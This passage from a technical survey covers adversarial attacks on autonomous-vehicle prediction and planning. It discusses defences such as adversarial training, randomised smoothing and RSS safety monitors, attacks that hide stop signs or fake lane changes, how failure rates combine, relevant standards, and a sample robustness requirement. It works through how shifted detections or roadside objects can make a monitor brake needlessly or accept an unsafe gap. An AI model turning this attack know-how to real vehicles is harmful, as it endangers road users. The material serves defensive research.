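Training with the stronger attacks alone cut the error under attack from 6.86 m to 3.88 m on a small version of the predictor AgentFormer, with shifts of up to half a metre. Adding the other two changes lowered that error only slightly, to 3.69 m, but cut the error without an attack from 2.61 m to 2.14 m, close to the original 2.05 m.

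For the full AgentFormer, the error under the same attack fell by 46%, from 5.09 m to 2.73 m, while the normal error rose by 3%. The attacker in this test had no limits on speed or acceleration, which makes the attack stronger than any real car could carry out. Cao and colleagues also repeated Zhang and colleagues' attack, which has such limits. The table gives the average displacement error in metres for shifts of up to a metre, counting only the best of five forecasts:

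| Defence | No attack | Attack without physical limits | Zhang and colleagues' attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.86 | 8.57 | 3.34 |
| Augmentation and smoothing | 2.13 | 6.62 | 3.44 |
| Detection and smoothing | 2.03 | 7.59 | 3.29 |
| Simple adversarial training | 2.56 | 6.81 | 3.52 |
| RobustTraj | 1.95 | 2.86 | 2.21 |

RobustTraj lowered the error under the more realistic attack by 34%, to only 13% above its own normal error. The older defences gave this predictor almost no protection, and two of the alternatives were slightly worse than no defence. The gains that Zhang and colleagues measured on their three models therefore don't carry over to every predictor.

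Cao and colleagues also connected AgentFormer to a planner that kept replanning. Attacks on the original predictor led to ten collisions, and retraining it with RobustTraj prevented all of them. Ten cases are too few to estimate the failure rate precisely. If the retrained predictor still caused a crash in a quarter of such cases, there would be about a 6% chance of seeing no crashes in ten.

### Why the training attacks should be drivable

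Cao and colleagues trained AgentFormer on two kinds of attack, the drivable paths from their AdvDO method and the less realistic ones from the earlier search. They then attacked both versions with AdvDO. Training on drivable paths removed 54% of the error that the attack added, compared with 37% for the other paths.

Training on the earlier search's paths made the model worse against that same search, raising its error from 2.34 m to 2.72 m. This fits the result for simple adversarial training in the table above. Both versions also became less reliable in normal traffic, where the share of forecasts that left the road rose from 4.7% to 8.1% after training on drivable paths and to 10.2% after training on the earlier search's paths. RobustTraj avoided most of this loss of reliability even though it trained on attacks without physical limits, so realistic attacks may matter less when the rest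 of the training keeps the model close to normal data.

*Semi-supervised Semantics-guided Adversarial Training for Robust Trajectory Prediction* (Jiao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) addresses the worry that a model learns to resist only the attacks used in training. Its network describes each path partly in terms a driver would use, such as whether the car is going straight, left or right, and how many seconds it is behind the car in front. When an attack makes the network misidentify the manoeuvre, training puts extra weight on correcting that mistake.

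The attacker again had full knowledge of the system. Across three datasets and three kinds of attack, the method reduced the error by between 26% and 73%. The paper gives the lower end as 32%, but its figures for one attack on Apolloscape give 26%. When trained only on attacks that push the forecast sideways, the method also cut the error from attacks along the lane by a third, twice the reduction from ordinary adversarial training.

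In normal traffic, the average displacement error rose by 5% on Apolloscape, 22% on Argoverse 1 and 52% on Argoverse 2. On Argoverse 1, plain smoothing without retraining was nearly as good as the new method against sideways attacks, which are the most likely to fake a lane change. Smoothing reduced the sideways error from 1.66 m to 0.75 m, compared with 0.61 m for the new method, and had a slightly lower error in normal traffic.

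More varied training data may help too, and shouldn't make normal forecasts worse. Using their STEP framework, Schumann and colleagues found that three predictors lost less accuracy under attack when trained on the large and diverse Argoverse 2 than when trained on rounD, a smaller set of roundabout recordings. A fourth, ADAPT, seemed more robust because of its design. *Real-Time Evaluation of Autonomous Systems under Adversarial Attacks* (2026) also concludes that a model's design and training method affect its robustness.

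### Averaging over random noise

Randomised smoothing doesn't flatten the observed path. It makes many copies of the path, adds different random noise to each, runs the predictor on all of them and averages the forecasts:

g(H) = [f(H + ε₁) + … + f(H + ε_N)] / N.

An attack depends on a precise pattern of small shifts, and the noise disturbs that pattern in most of the copies. Schumann, Figueiredo and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating randomized smoothing as a defense against adversarial attacks in trajectory prediction*, used 20 copies. They added the noise either to the positions or to the acceleration and steering, which keeps the copies drivable. The table shows some of their best results, with noise of 0.25 m and attacks that shift the path by up to a metre:

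| Predictor and traffic | Noise added to | Normal error, before and after (m) | Error under attack, before and after (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectron++, roundabouts | Controls, with retraining | 0.12 → 0.38 | 6.34 → 1.10 |
| ADAPT, roundabouts | Controls | 0.54 → 0.49 | 0.75 → 0.57 |
| Trajectron++, simulated left turns | Positions | 0.47 → 0.47 | 2.06 → 2.02 |
| ADAPT, simulated left turns | Controls | 1.17 → 1.16 | 2.95 → 1.43 |

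The defence is effective for ADAPT and doesn't reduce its accuracy. For Trajectron++, it either triples the normal error, an increase of only 26 cm, or hardly helps. Even for ADAPT, adding noise to the positions instead of the controls nearly tripled the normal error at roundabouts, from 0.54 m to 1.50 m, so developers have to tune the method for each model and kind of traffic.

The attack was white-box and aimed to increase the predictor's error. An adaptive attacker would target the average instead, by computing the effect of each shift over many noisy copies, and would probably be more effective. Averaging can also fail at junctions. If half the copies produce a forecast of a left turn and half produce a forecast of driving straight on, the average path runs between the two, where no car would go.

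Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *TrajRS*, avoid the second problem by choosing the most central forecasts instead of averaging. They also use the noise to prove how large an attack a pedestrian predictor can withstand. They first set a distance s and call a forecast safe if its average error is at most s. They then run the predictor on up to 10,000 noisy copies and calculate p, a cautious estimate of how often the forecast is safe. If σ is the size of the noise and Φ⁻¹ the inverse of the normal distribution function, no attack smaller than

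R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

can bring the share of safe forecasts below one half. This holds for every attacker, adaptive or not. With σ = 0.3 m and p = 0.99, R is 0.3 × 2.33, or about 0.7 m.

R limits the combined size of all shifts, which is the square root of the sum of their squares. A combined shift of 0.7 m, spread evenly over the eight positions that these predictors receive, moves each by only 25 cm. An attacker who can move every position by a metre can produce a combined shift of 2.8 m. Noise of 1 m can cover that, since R reaches 3.2 m if all 10,000 copies give safe forecasts. With that much noise, the normal error of the predictor MemoNet rose from 0.21 m to 0.59 m, while that of Trajectron++ fell slightly.

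The proof is limited evidence of safety on the road. Zhang, Jin and colleagues set s at 2 m in their main test, and an error of that size can place a pedestrian on the pavement instead of in the road, or the reverse. The test also counts only the best of 20 forecasts, and a planner doesn't know which one that is. In a stricter test that considers all the forecasts for one pedestrian, AgentFormer got no guarantee until s was 3 m. Calculating p also requires the pedestrian's true future path, so the method can certify a predictor on recorded scenes but can't check in a moving vehicle whether the current forecast is reliable.

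### Retraining the planner

End-to-end planners need a different form of adversarial training because an attack on the image affects detection, forecasting and planning together. In *Module-wise Adaptive Adversarial Training for End-to-end Autonomous Driving*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) add disturbances to the input of every part of the network, not just to the image. They also adjust the weight of each part during training so that none dominates. The table gives the average distance in metres between the planned and recorded paths over three seconds. PGD is projected gradient descent, and AutoAttack is a set of strong standard attacks.

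| Condition | UniAD, original | UniAD, retrained | VAD, original | VAD, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 1.08 | 1.28 | 0.73 | 1.08 |
| PGD | 2.43 | 1.72 | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| AutoAttack | 2.55 | 1.78 | 1.35 | 1.24 |

Retraining UniAD lowered its error under attack by about 30% but raised its error in normal driving by 19%. For VAD, retraining looks like a poor choice, because it raised the normal error by 48% and the retrained planner did worse without an attack than the original did under PGD. The VAD figures are also odd. The retrained planner apparently drove better under PGD than without an attack, so either the attack was weak or the normal figure is wrong.

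Zhang, Wang and colleagues also tested adaptive attacks that disturb the connections inside the network. Retraining reduced UniAD's error under the worst of these attacks by 58%, to about 2.5 m, still twice the normal error. An attacker would need access to the vehicle's computer to disturb these connections.

In closed-loop tests in CARLA, an attack lowered VAD's driving score from 37.72 to 25.64. After the planner was retrained as a defence, its score under attack is given as 35.39 in the paper's table but 26.87 in the text. The defence recovered about 80% of the loss if the table is correct, or about 10% if the text is.

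Retraining can also prepare a planner for hostile driving. In *VCAT*, Cai, Cui and colleagues (2024) trained a simulated car to crash into a learned planner at intersections, rewarding it for causing crashes and for finding unfamiliar situations. They then trained the planner against this attacker. Afterwards, the planner avoided a crash in 89% to 97% of encounters with a different learned attacker, depending on the intersection. A planner trained only with randomly placed cars avoided a crash in 16% to 77% of encounters with VCAT's attacker.

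Cai and colleagues did not run the hardest test, in which a new attacker learns to exploit the retrained planner, though they list adaptive adversaries as future work. They also measured only crashes, so a planner that had simply learned to wait at every intersection would score very well.

### Rules that can veto a plan

A rule-based monitor checks each plan against fixed rules and replaces any plan that breaks them with a safe manoeuvre, usually braking. It isn't meant to make the neural network more robust. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) introduced the best-known set of rules, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). According to Hasuo's *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), RSS aims to break safety down into concrete conditions that software can check, with a mathematical proof that a vehicle meeting them avoids collisions.

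The simplest rule concerns a car that follows another in the same lane. *Efficient statistical validation with edge cases to evaluate Highly Automated Vehicles* (2020) gives the minimum safe distance as

d = v₁ρ + aρ²/2 + (v₁ + aρ)²/(2b) − v₂²/(2B),

or zero if the result is negative. Here v₁ is the speed of the rear car and v₂ that of the front car. The rule assumes the worst case, in which the front car suddenly brakes as hard as it can, at B. During its reaction time ρ, the rear car still accelerates at a, which accounts for the first two terms. It then brakes at b or harder, and the third term is its braking distance. The last term is the distance that the front car covers before it stops.

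If both cars drive at 20 m/s (72 km/h), with ρ = 0.5 s, a = 2 m/s², b = 4 m/s² and B = 8 m/s², the safe distance is 10 + 0.25 + 55.1 − 25, or about 40 m. If the gap is smaller, the situation counts as dangerous under RSS, and the rear car must make the *proper response*, which here means braking at b or harder after the reaction time. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) formally verifies this rule and the one for two cars driving towards each other, where both share the responsibility for avoiding a crash.

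The monitor's formula assumes the worst case, so it requires neither a forecast nor information about the other driver's intentions. An attacker who misleads the prediction model therefore cannot make the monitor approve a gap that is too small. This is a considerable advantage over the other defences, which only reduce the forecast error.

However, RSS guarantees only that the vehicle won't cause a crash, not that it won't be in one. If the ego vehicle brakes hard for a lane change that never comes and the car behind hits it, the driver behind is responsible under RSS for keeping too little distance. A monitor that enforces only these distances would allow the needless braking, as long as it was no harder than B, and would also allow a permanent stop in front of two cardboard boxes.

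The proof also holds only if the system detects the front car, the distance and both speeds are correct, and the assumptions about braking are right. A missed detection disables the rule. On a wet road, the ego vehicle may not reach the 4 m/s² deceleration that the calculation assumes.

An attacker who can shift a detected box can make the monitor brake unnecessarily or accept an unsafe gap. In the example, suppose the true gap is a safe 45 m. If the attacker shifts the box backward relative to the front car by 30 cm per frame, at ten frames a second, the front car appears to travel at 17 m/s instead of 20. The required distance rises to 47 m, so the monitor brakes. Shifting the box forward at the same rate makes the front car appear to travel at 23 m/s. The required distance then falls to 32 m, and the monitor accepts a gap that is 8 m too short.

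Someone can also trigger the veto without deceiving any sensor. A driver who moves in 25 m ahead of the ego vehicle at the same speed makes the gap too small, and the ego vehicle then has to brake at 4 m/s² until it has slowed by about 10 km/h. The effect is modest, but that driver or others can repeat it. A false detection of a stationary object is worse. With v₂ = 0, the required distance is 65 m, so the vehicle brakes at once for a false object 50 m ahead and may stop in a live lane.

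Shorter required distances would make the veto harder to trigger. With B = 6 m/s², the required distance in the example falls from 40 m to 32 m, but the vehicle could then hit a car that brakes harder than 6 m/s². The buffers around roadside objects involve the same trade-off.

A second, independent sensor such as radar doesn't fully resolve the conflict either, because the monitor needs a rule for when the sensors disagree. If it brakes when either sensor reports danger, an attacker can stop the vehicle by fooling just one. If it brakes only when both do, fooling one is enough to prevent braking. A milder response, such as slowing gently until the sensors agree, limits the harm from a false alarm but leaves less distance to brake if the danger is real.

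## How much robustness can be assigned to prediction and planning

None of these defences makes prediction or planning immune to attack, and no detector is immune either. A manufacturer that uses robustness allocation therefore allows perception to make certain errors, as long as the later modules can cope with them.

### The case for relying on later modules

A wrong bounding box in a detector's output causes harm only if it makes the vehicle brake or steer when it shouldn't, or fail to when it should. If the tracker would discard the error anyway, preventing it in the detector does not improve safety. The planner already has to handle ordinary perception mistakes, so it can provide some protection against attacks with little extra effort. How much protection it provides depends on whether the effects of attacks on perception actually weaken before they reach the vehicle's driving decisions.

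In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) tested this with patterns that hide stop signs from detectors. They printed full-size signs with patterns from three earlier attacks, filmed them from 45 m down to 4 m away, and measured how often four detectors missed the sign in each distance range. In a simulator, they then removed the sign from the detector's output at the same rates. A tracker, a planner from Apollo and standard controllers drove the car towards the sign at 25, 30 and 35 mph (40 to 56 km/h), ten times at each speed.

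The detectors missed the sign between 5% and 71% of the time, averaged over all distances, yet the car never crossed the stop line. The patterns worked best from far away, where a miss matters least. At 30 mph, the car needs about 15 m to stop. Under one attack, the YOLO v3 detector still found the sign in 90.4% of images taken from 15 to 20 m, so the tracker had registered the sign before the car had to brake.

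This is good news for allocation, but the contrast between 71% and zero is misleading. The 71% comes from YOLO v2, which never detected even an unaltered sign beyond 20 m. It missed the unaltered sign about 66% of the time under the same averaging, so the pattern added only about five percentage points.

The later modules had compensated for one of the earlier attacks partly because the car could brake late and hard. Its stopping distances, about 15 m from 30 mph and 20 m from 35 mph, correspond to a deceleration of 6 m/s². Wang, Luo and colleagues repeated that attack at 35 mph with braking limited to 3.4 m/s², which lengthens the stopping distance to 36 m. The car then crossed the stop line in 20% of runs with Apollo's tracker settings and in 50% with Autoware's.

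### Attacks designed for the whole vehicle

Wang, Luo and colleagues then redesigned the attacks around the vehicle, a method they call SysAdv. A camera with focal length f shows a sign of width L at distance D with an apparent width of s = Lf/D. If the car drives at a constant speed v and the camera takes η images a second, the number of images per unit of apparent width is

ηLf / (vs²).

The sign is small in most of the images. Earlier attacks gave every size equal weight when computing the pattern, whereas SysAdv weights each size s by 1/s². It also considers only the distances from where the detector first finds the sign to where the car must start braking. Hiding the sign any later is unnecessary because the car can no longer stop in time.

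The table shows how often the car crossed the stop line, in ten runs per row:

| Attack and detector | Speed | Original attack | SysAdv |
|---|---|---|---|
| RP2, YOLO v2 | 25 mph | 0% | 100% |
| FTE, YOLO v3 | 25 mph | 0% | 40% |
| FTE, YOLO v3 | 30 mph | 0% | 100% |
| FTE, YOLO v5 | 25 mph | 0% | 10% |
| FTE, YOLO v5 | 30 mph | 0% | 80% |
| FTE, YOLO v5 | 35 mph | 0% | 100% |

For YOLO v5, the redesign raised the average rate of missed signs from 41% to 62%. The original attack on YOLO v2 had a higher rate, 71%, but caused no violations. An engineer comparing average miss rates would therefore have ranked the dangerous attack as the milder one.

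Some earlier attacks remain effective. Wang, Luo and colleagues also tested a printed T-shirt that hides a pedestrian. The original pattern led to a collision in 47% of runs on average, and the SysAdv version in 82%.

All these attacks were white-box, and the driving took place in simulation. The simulator removed the sign from each image independently at random. On a real road, a pattern that fools the detector in one image will probably fool it in the next, where the angle and light are similar. Independent misses rarely produce the long gap that makes a tracker drop an object, so the danger may be greater on a real road than in the simulation.

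Tests on production cars are more encouraging. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested sign-hiding patterns on four car models from best-selling US brands. They had no access to the cars' software, so they computed the patterns on public detectors and relied on the attacks transferring to the cars. The patterns had no effect in 28 of 30 combinations of sign, attack, public detector and car. The overall success rate was 6.7%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the papers that introduced the attacks.

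But an existing attack worked every time against the sign recognition in certain cars. An attacker who finds such a combination of attack and car can ignore the average success rate. The results also don't distinguish attacks that failed to fool the detector from attacks that fooled it but whose effect then faded.

*SoK*, the 2025 survey of sensor attacks, shows how much an attack's success depends on the details of the later modules. Apollo uses its neural predictor only for objects that are close, and only where the road has no clear lane markings. Otherwise it relies mainly on the lanes to make its forecast. It also smooths observed paths and may make no forecast for an object that hardly moves. The attack with cardboard beside a parked car needs a false forecast for that car, so according to the survey it would fail against Apollo. The survey also found that researchers had tested only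 4 of 59 attacks on detection or localisation against a system that combines several kinds of sensor.

Prediction and planning can also make an attack easier. Faking a nearby object is difficult against a modern lidar, because a close object should produce many laser reflections. An attacker can instead fake a moving object further away whose predicted path leads to just in front of the ego vehicle. The planner then brakes for the predicted conflict.

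### Why the failure rates cannot simply be multiplied

The appeal of allocation is that two imperfect modules can form a much safer chain. The following figures are invented to illustrate this. Suppose perception fails in 1 of 100 encounters with another road user, and the planner fails to cope with 1 of 100 of those failures. Harm then follows in

0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001,

or 1 of 10,000 encounters. Now suppose an attacker still makes perception fail only once in 100 encounters but can choose the error. If the chosen errors defeat the planner half the time, harm follows in

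0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005,

or 1 of 200 encounters. That is 50 times as often, although perception fails no more often than before and nobody has changed the planner.

If A stands for a perception failure and B for a planner failure, the calculation is

P(harm) = P(A) × P(B | A),

where P(B | A) is the probability that the planner fails given that perception has failed. This probability depends on which errors perception makes. A test with random errors estimates it for the errors that the detector usually makes, but an attacker doesn't choose from that distribution.

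Suppose one perception error in a million always defeats the planner. A test with 10,000 random errors has only a 1% chance of including one, so the planner will almost certainly pass. A test would need about three million random errors to have a 95% chance. An attacker who knows the error and can produce it will use it every time. The adversarial perception errors that Sadeghi and colleagues found in simulation were of this kind, since the driving system had already passed its random tests.

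The figure of one half has not been measured, and the true figure might be far lower because many of the errors found so far are fragile. Only physical tests can establish it.

Multiplying the rates from separate tests also assumes that the planner fails as often after a perception failure as it does in general. That assumption is doubtful even without an attacker. Heavy rain can both obscure a camera's view and lengthen the braking distance, so the planner has to cope with missed detections when it has less room to react.

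An attacker can try to make tracking and prediction fail together. *SoK* describes an attack that makes the detector label a nearby car as a motorcycle for half a second. In a test on nuScenes data, the tracker treated the motorcycle as a new object and dropped the car's old track. The new track was too short for a forecast, so the car also disappeared from the prediction. The test shows that a single wrong label can disable both functions, though it did not include a planner or a moving vehicle.

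Safeguards that share data with the attacked module may fail with it. Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System*, tested this in closed-loop simulation with OpenPilot. This system keeps a car in its lane and at a distance from the car ahead while a human driver supervises. They imitated a printed patch on the car ahead by adding 10 to 38 m to the perceived distance. Without safeguards, all 120 runs ended in an accident.

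Automatic emergency braking prevented all of these accidents when it had its own, unaffected sensor. When it relied on the falsified distance, it prevented only 19%. Counting emergency braking as an independent layer in the second case would have overstated the protection fivefold. (OpenPilot also crashed in 12 of 120 runs without an attack, so the attack did not cause every accident.)

Adding a safeguard can do harm. When Chen and colleagues falsified both the distance and the curvature of the lane, a simulated driver alone prevented 69% of accidents. With emergency braking and limits on the control commands added, only 50% to 52% were prevented. They blame the emergency braking, which overrides the driver's steering. But the command limits may be the cause, because in their results the driver and the limits together prevented only 38% without emergency braking. In either case, testing each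 safeguard separately would not have revealed the conflict.

The formula also leaves out attacks that need no perception failure. The full version is

P(harm) = P(A) × P(B | A) + P(not A) × P(B | not A).

An attack that places two boxes beside a narrow lane counts toward the second term, because Apollo detects the boxes correctly and stops anyway. If perception worked in 99 of 100 encounters, and the boxes stopped the vehicle in half of those 99, this term alone would be 0.99 × 0.5, or about 0.5. A better detector would not reduce it. Finding such flaws requires examining the planner itself, for instance by testing planning invariants.

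### Avoiding crashes and still driving on

A planner that never moves the car could meet almost any limit on the crashes it causes. Its share of the robustness requirement must therefore cover both avoiding collisions and continuing to drive when the road is clear.

Suppose a planner brakes when the forecast probability that a neighbouring car will cut in exceeds 50%. An attacker can hide a real lane change by pushing the forecast below 50%, or fake one by pushing it above 50%. Lowering the threshold to 10% makes hiding a lane change harder but faking one easier, and raising it has the opposite effect. A manufacturer who tests only for collisions will therefore keep lowering the threshold, which makes it easier for an attacker to stop the vehicle by faking a lane change.

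The production cars that Wang, Xie and colleagues tested have a similar trade-off in how they store signs. Once such a car has detected a sign, it keeps the sign in memory until it has passed it, however long that takes. An attacker who wants to hide a sign therefore has to fool the detector at every moment when it could register the sign, while one success is enough to fake a sign.

If the detector has n independent chances to register a sign and the attack succeeds at each with probability p, the success rates are

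pⁿ for hiding a sign, and 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ for faking one.

If a car has ten chances to detect a sign, an attack that works 90% of the time hides the sign in only 35% of approaches, while an attack that works 10% of the time makes a false sign appear in 65%. These numbers are illustrative, but Wang, Xie and colleagues found the same asymmetry with more detailed measures. When they accounted for the memory, the success rates of some published hiding attacks fell from roughly 50% to 90% to 6.6% or less. The same memory could make a driverless car stop on a clear road after briefly detecting a false stop sign.

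Measures already exist for both safety and functionality. The survey *SoK: On the Semantic AI Security in Autonomous Driving* (2022) presents a test platform that records trip delays as well as collisions and traffic violations. *Towards Benchmarking and Assessing the Safety and Robustness of Autonomous Driving* (2025) groups the usual measures into safety (such as the collision rate), functionality (such as the share of the route completed), and etiquette (such as average acceleration).

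Combining route completion and infractions into one score can hide the trade-off between them. *AD²* (2026), a study of attacks on end-to-end planners, uses a common driving score that multiplies the percentage of the route completed by a penalty factor for infractions. A vehicle that stalls halfway without an infraction scores 50 × 1 = 50. One that completes the route but commits an infraction with a factor of 0.5 also scores 100 × 0.5 = 50. Both would meet a requirement that specified only a score of at least 50.

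*Adversarial Flow Matching for Imperceptible Attacks on End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) separately counts collisions, departures from the road, vehicles that stand still for too long and trips that exceed their time limit. It treats freezing as less severe than being steered off the road. That is reasonable for a single car in a quiet street, but the severity of a stall depends on where it happens. In San Francisco, a stalled robotaxi held up an ambulance for 40 minutes.

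### What the standards require

No standard specifies how much robustness against attacks a manufacturer may assign to the planner. ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers hazards caused by a system's inadequate specification or performance rather than by a malfunction. It includes reasonably foreseeable misuse but excludes cybersecurity threats and deliberate actions that clearly violate the system's intended use. Compliance is therefore not evidence that a planner can cope with errors chosen by an attacker.

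The boundary is awkward for attacks that use ordinary objects. If a refuse collector leaves two boxes beside a lane and a vehicle brakes dangerously for them, the cause is an inadequate planner, which ISO 21448 covers. If an attacker puts the boxes there, the standard's exclusions may apply, although the flaw and its repair are the same. A manufacturer can fix many such flaws under this standard without deciding who might exploit them. ISO 21448 also covers remote assistance that can affect a vehicle's decisions and lead to a hazard, which is relevant to cars that stop and wait for a remote agent's answer.

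ISO/SAE 21434, the standard for cybersecurity engineering in road vehicles, covers attacks. It requires manufacturers to identify threats, rate how feasible and harmful they are, and decide what to do about the risk, but it doesn't prescribe technical solutions. A manufacturer may decide to rely on the planner to withstand a certain attack, but the standard doesn't specify what success rate would justify that decision.

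ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), comes closest to addressing the problem of allocation. It applies wherever a manufacturer allocates safety requirements to AI, whether the AI performs the driving function or acts as a safety mechanism. That would include a neural predictor or planner meant to compensate for perception errors. According to its introduction, it can't give detailed requirements for reaching an acceptable risk because applications vary too much and the technology changes quickly. It instead calls for a project-specific assurance argument and leaves hazard analysis to other standards.

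The scope of ISO/PAS 8800 lists inadequate outputs, systematic errors and random hardware errors, but doesn't mention attacks. A draft from August 2024 includes headings on robust learning and redundant architectures in an informative, non-binding annex. The specification may soon change, since ISO marked it for revision in February 2026.

UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products, requires a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the vehicle is acceptably safe. According to Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues, UL 4600 and ISO/PAS 8800 both stress how a model's errors connect to failures of the whole system, and the need to know which types of error matter for safety. A claim that the planner tolerates certain errors would have to appear in the safety case with its own evidence, and results from tests with random errors would support that claim only for random errors.

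IEEE 2846 defines a minimum set of assumptions that developers of safety models have to consider about the reasonably foreseeable behaviour of other road users, such as how hard the car ahead might brake. Safety monitors like RSS depend on such assumptions. These assumptions could also help to define an attacker's limits, since a driver who stays within foreseeable behaviour shouldn't be able to cause a crash by misleading the predictor. But they describe the real behaviour of road users, so they don't limit the output of a manipulated sensor.

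A manufacturer who follows all five documents still has to choose the errors that the planner must withstand and show that it does.

### A sample requirement

The requirement below is an illustration. All its numbers are invented, and it covers only lane following by a vehicle with separate perception, prediction and planning modules.

| Part | Illustrative requirement for prediction and planning |
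|---|---|
| Situation | Speeds of 30 to 60 km/h on a dry road with lanes 2.7 to 3.7 m wide |
| Attacker's car | One car that stays in its own lane and within the steering and braking limits of an ordinary car |
| Attacker's objects | Up to two stationary objects, entirely outside the ego vehicle's lane |
| Perception errors | One road user's position wrong by up to 0.5 m for up to 1 s, or that road user missing for up to 0.3 s |
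| Attacker's knowledge | Full knowledge of the predictor, the planner and their defences |
| Collision criterion | No collision in any scene where the vehicle avoids one with correct perception and a correct forecast |
| Availability criterion | If the lane is clear, no braking harder than 2 m/s², no more than 20 s of delay and no need for remote help |
| Test method | Closed-loop simulation of 300 new scenes, with an adaptive search of 1,000 attempts per scene, then repeats on a test track |

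The comparison with correct inputs excludes crashes that even a perfect forecast couldn't prevent. The availability criterion allows the vehicle to creep through a narrow gap, which may be sensible, but not to brake sharply or wait indefinitely for the objects to move.

The same version of the planner has to meet both criteria. Otherwise a manufacturer could pass the collision test with a cautious version and the availability test with a less cautious one.

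The tests have to be closed-loop because replanning changes the result. For example, it roughly halved most of the failures that AdvDO caused. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) argues for closed-loop tests on hardware, citing the stop-sign results of Wang, Luo and colleagues. A test track is too slow and expensive for thousands of attempts, so the sample requirement includes track tests only to check whether the worst simulated attacks also work on a real car.

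Every scene also needs several runs without an attack, because simulated driving can vary by chance, as it can in the simulator Teymoorianfard and colleagues used. A tester could do 20 such runs. If the vehicle brakes harder than 2 m/s² in some of them, the planner has a fault that needs fixing first, and the tester can learn little about attacks from the scene.

A scene counts as failed if the search finds at least one attack that breaks a criterion. If none of the 300 scenes fails, the manufacturer can say with 95% confidence that this search would succeed in fewer than 1% of similar scenes, because 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05. This is a narrower claim than "fewer than 1% of attacks succeed". A better search might find attacks that this one missed, as SysAdv did with the stop signs, so the manufacturer would have to repeat the test when stronger search methods appear.

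Published results suggest that the sample requirement would be hard to meet. Apollo's fixed buffer would fail the availability criterion when two boxes stand beside a 2.7 m lane. The vehicle that Zhang, Zhang and Mao attacked with false data from another car would also fail it. In their simulation, the false data shifted a neighbouring car by no more than 0.5 m and slowed the attacked vehicle by an average of 11.7 km/h within a second, a deceleration of about 3.3 m/s².

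That attack also shows that the planner isn't always the best place for a defence. Zhang, Zhang and Mao built *PoseGuard*, a detector for falsified positions, which recognised the attack in all 22 closed-loop runs. If it worked as well against an attacker who knew about it, a manufacturer could make perception responsible for stopping this attack. The planner then wouldn't have to ignore sideways movements of half a metre, some of which are real.

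The limits in the table also set a requirement for perception. The planner only has to withstand a position error of up to 0.5 m, so the perception team must show that an attacker can't cause a larger one. This would be difficult with present detectors. Cardboard beside a parked car sometimes reversed the car's detected heading, an error that the sample requirement assigns to neither module. One such gap can be enough for an attacker, and gaps are easy to overlook when separate teams or suppliers test their own parts.

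An end-to-end planner has no boundary of this kind, so the manufacturer could infer little about what reaches the planning part of the network from a 0.5 m limit on the position of a box. It would have to state the attacker's limits in terms of the camera image or the physical scene and apply both criteria to the whole system. The manufacturer could still assign a separate safety monitor its own share of the robustness, provided the monitor uses sensor data that the attack doesn't affect.
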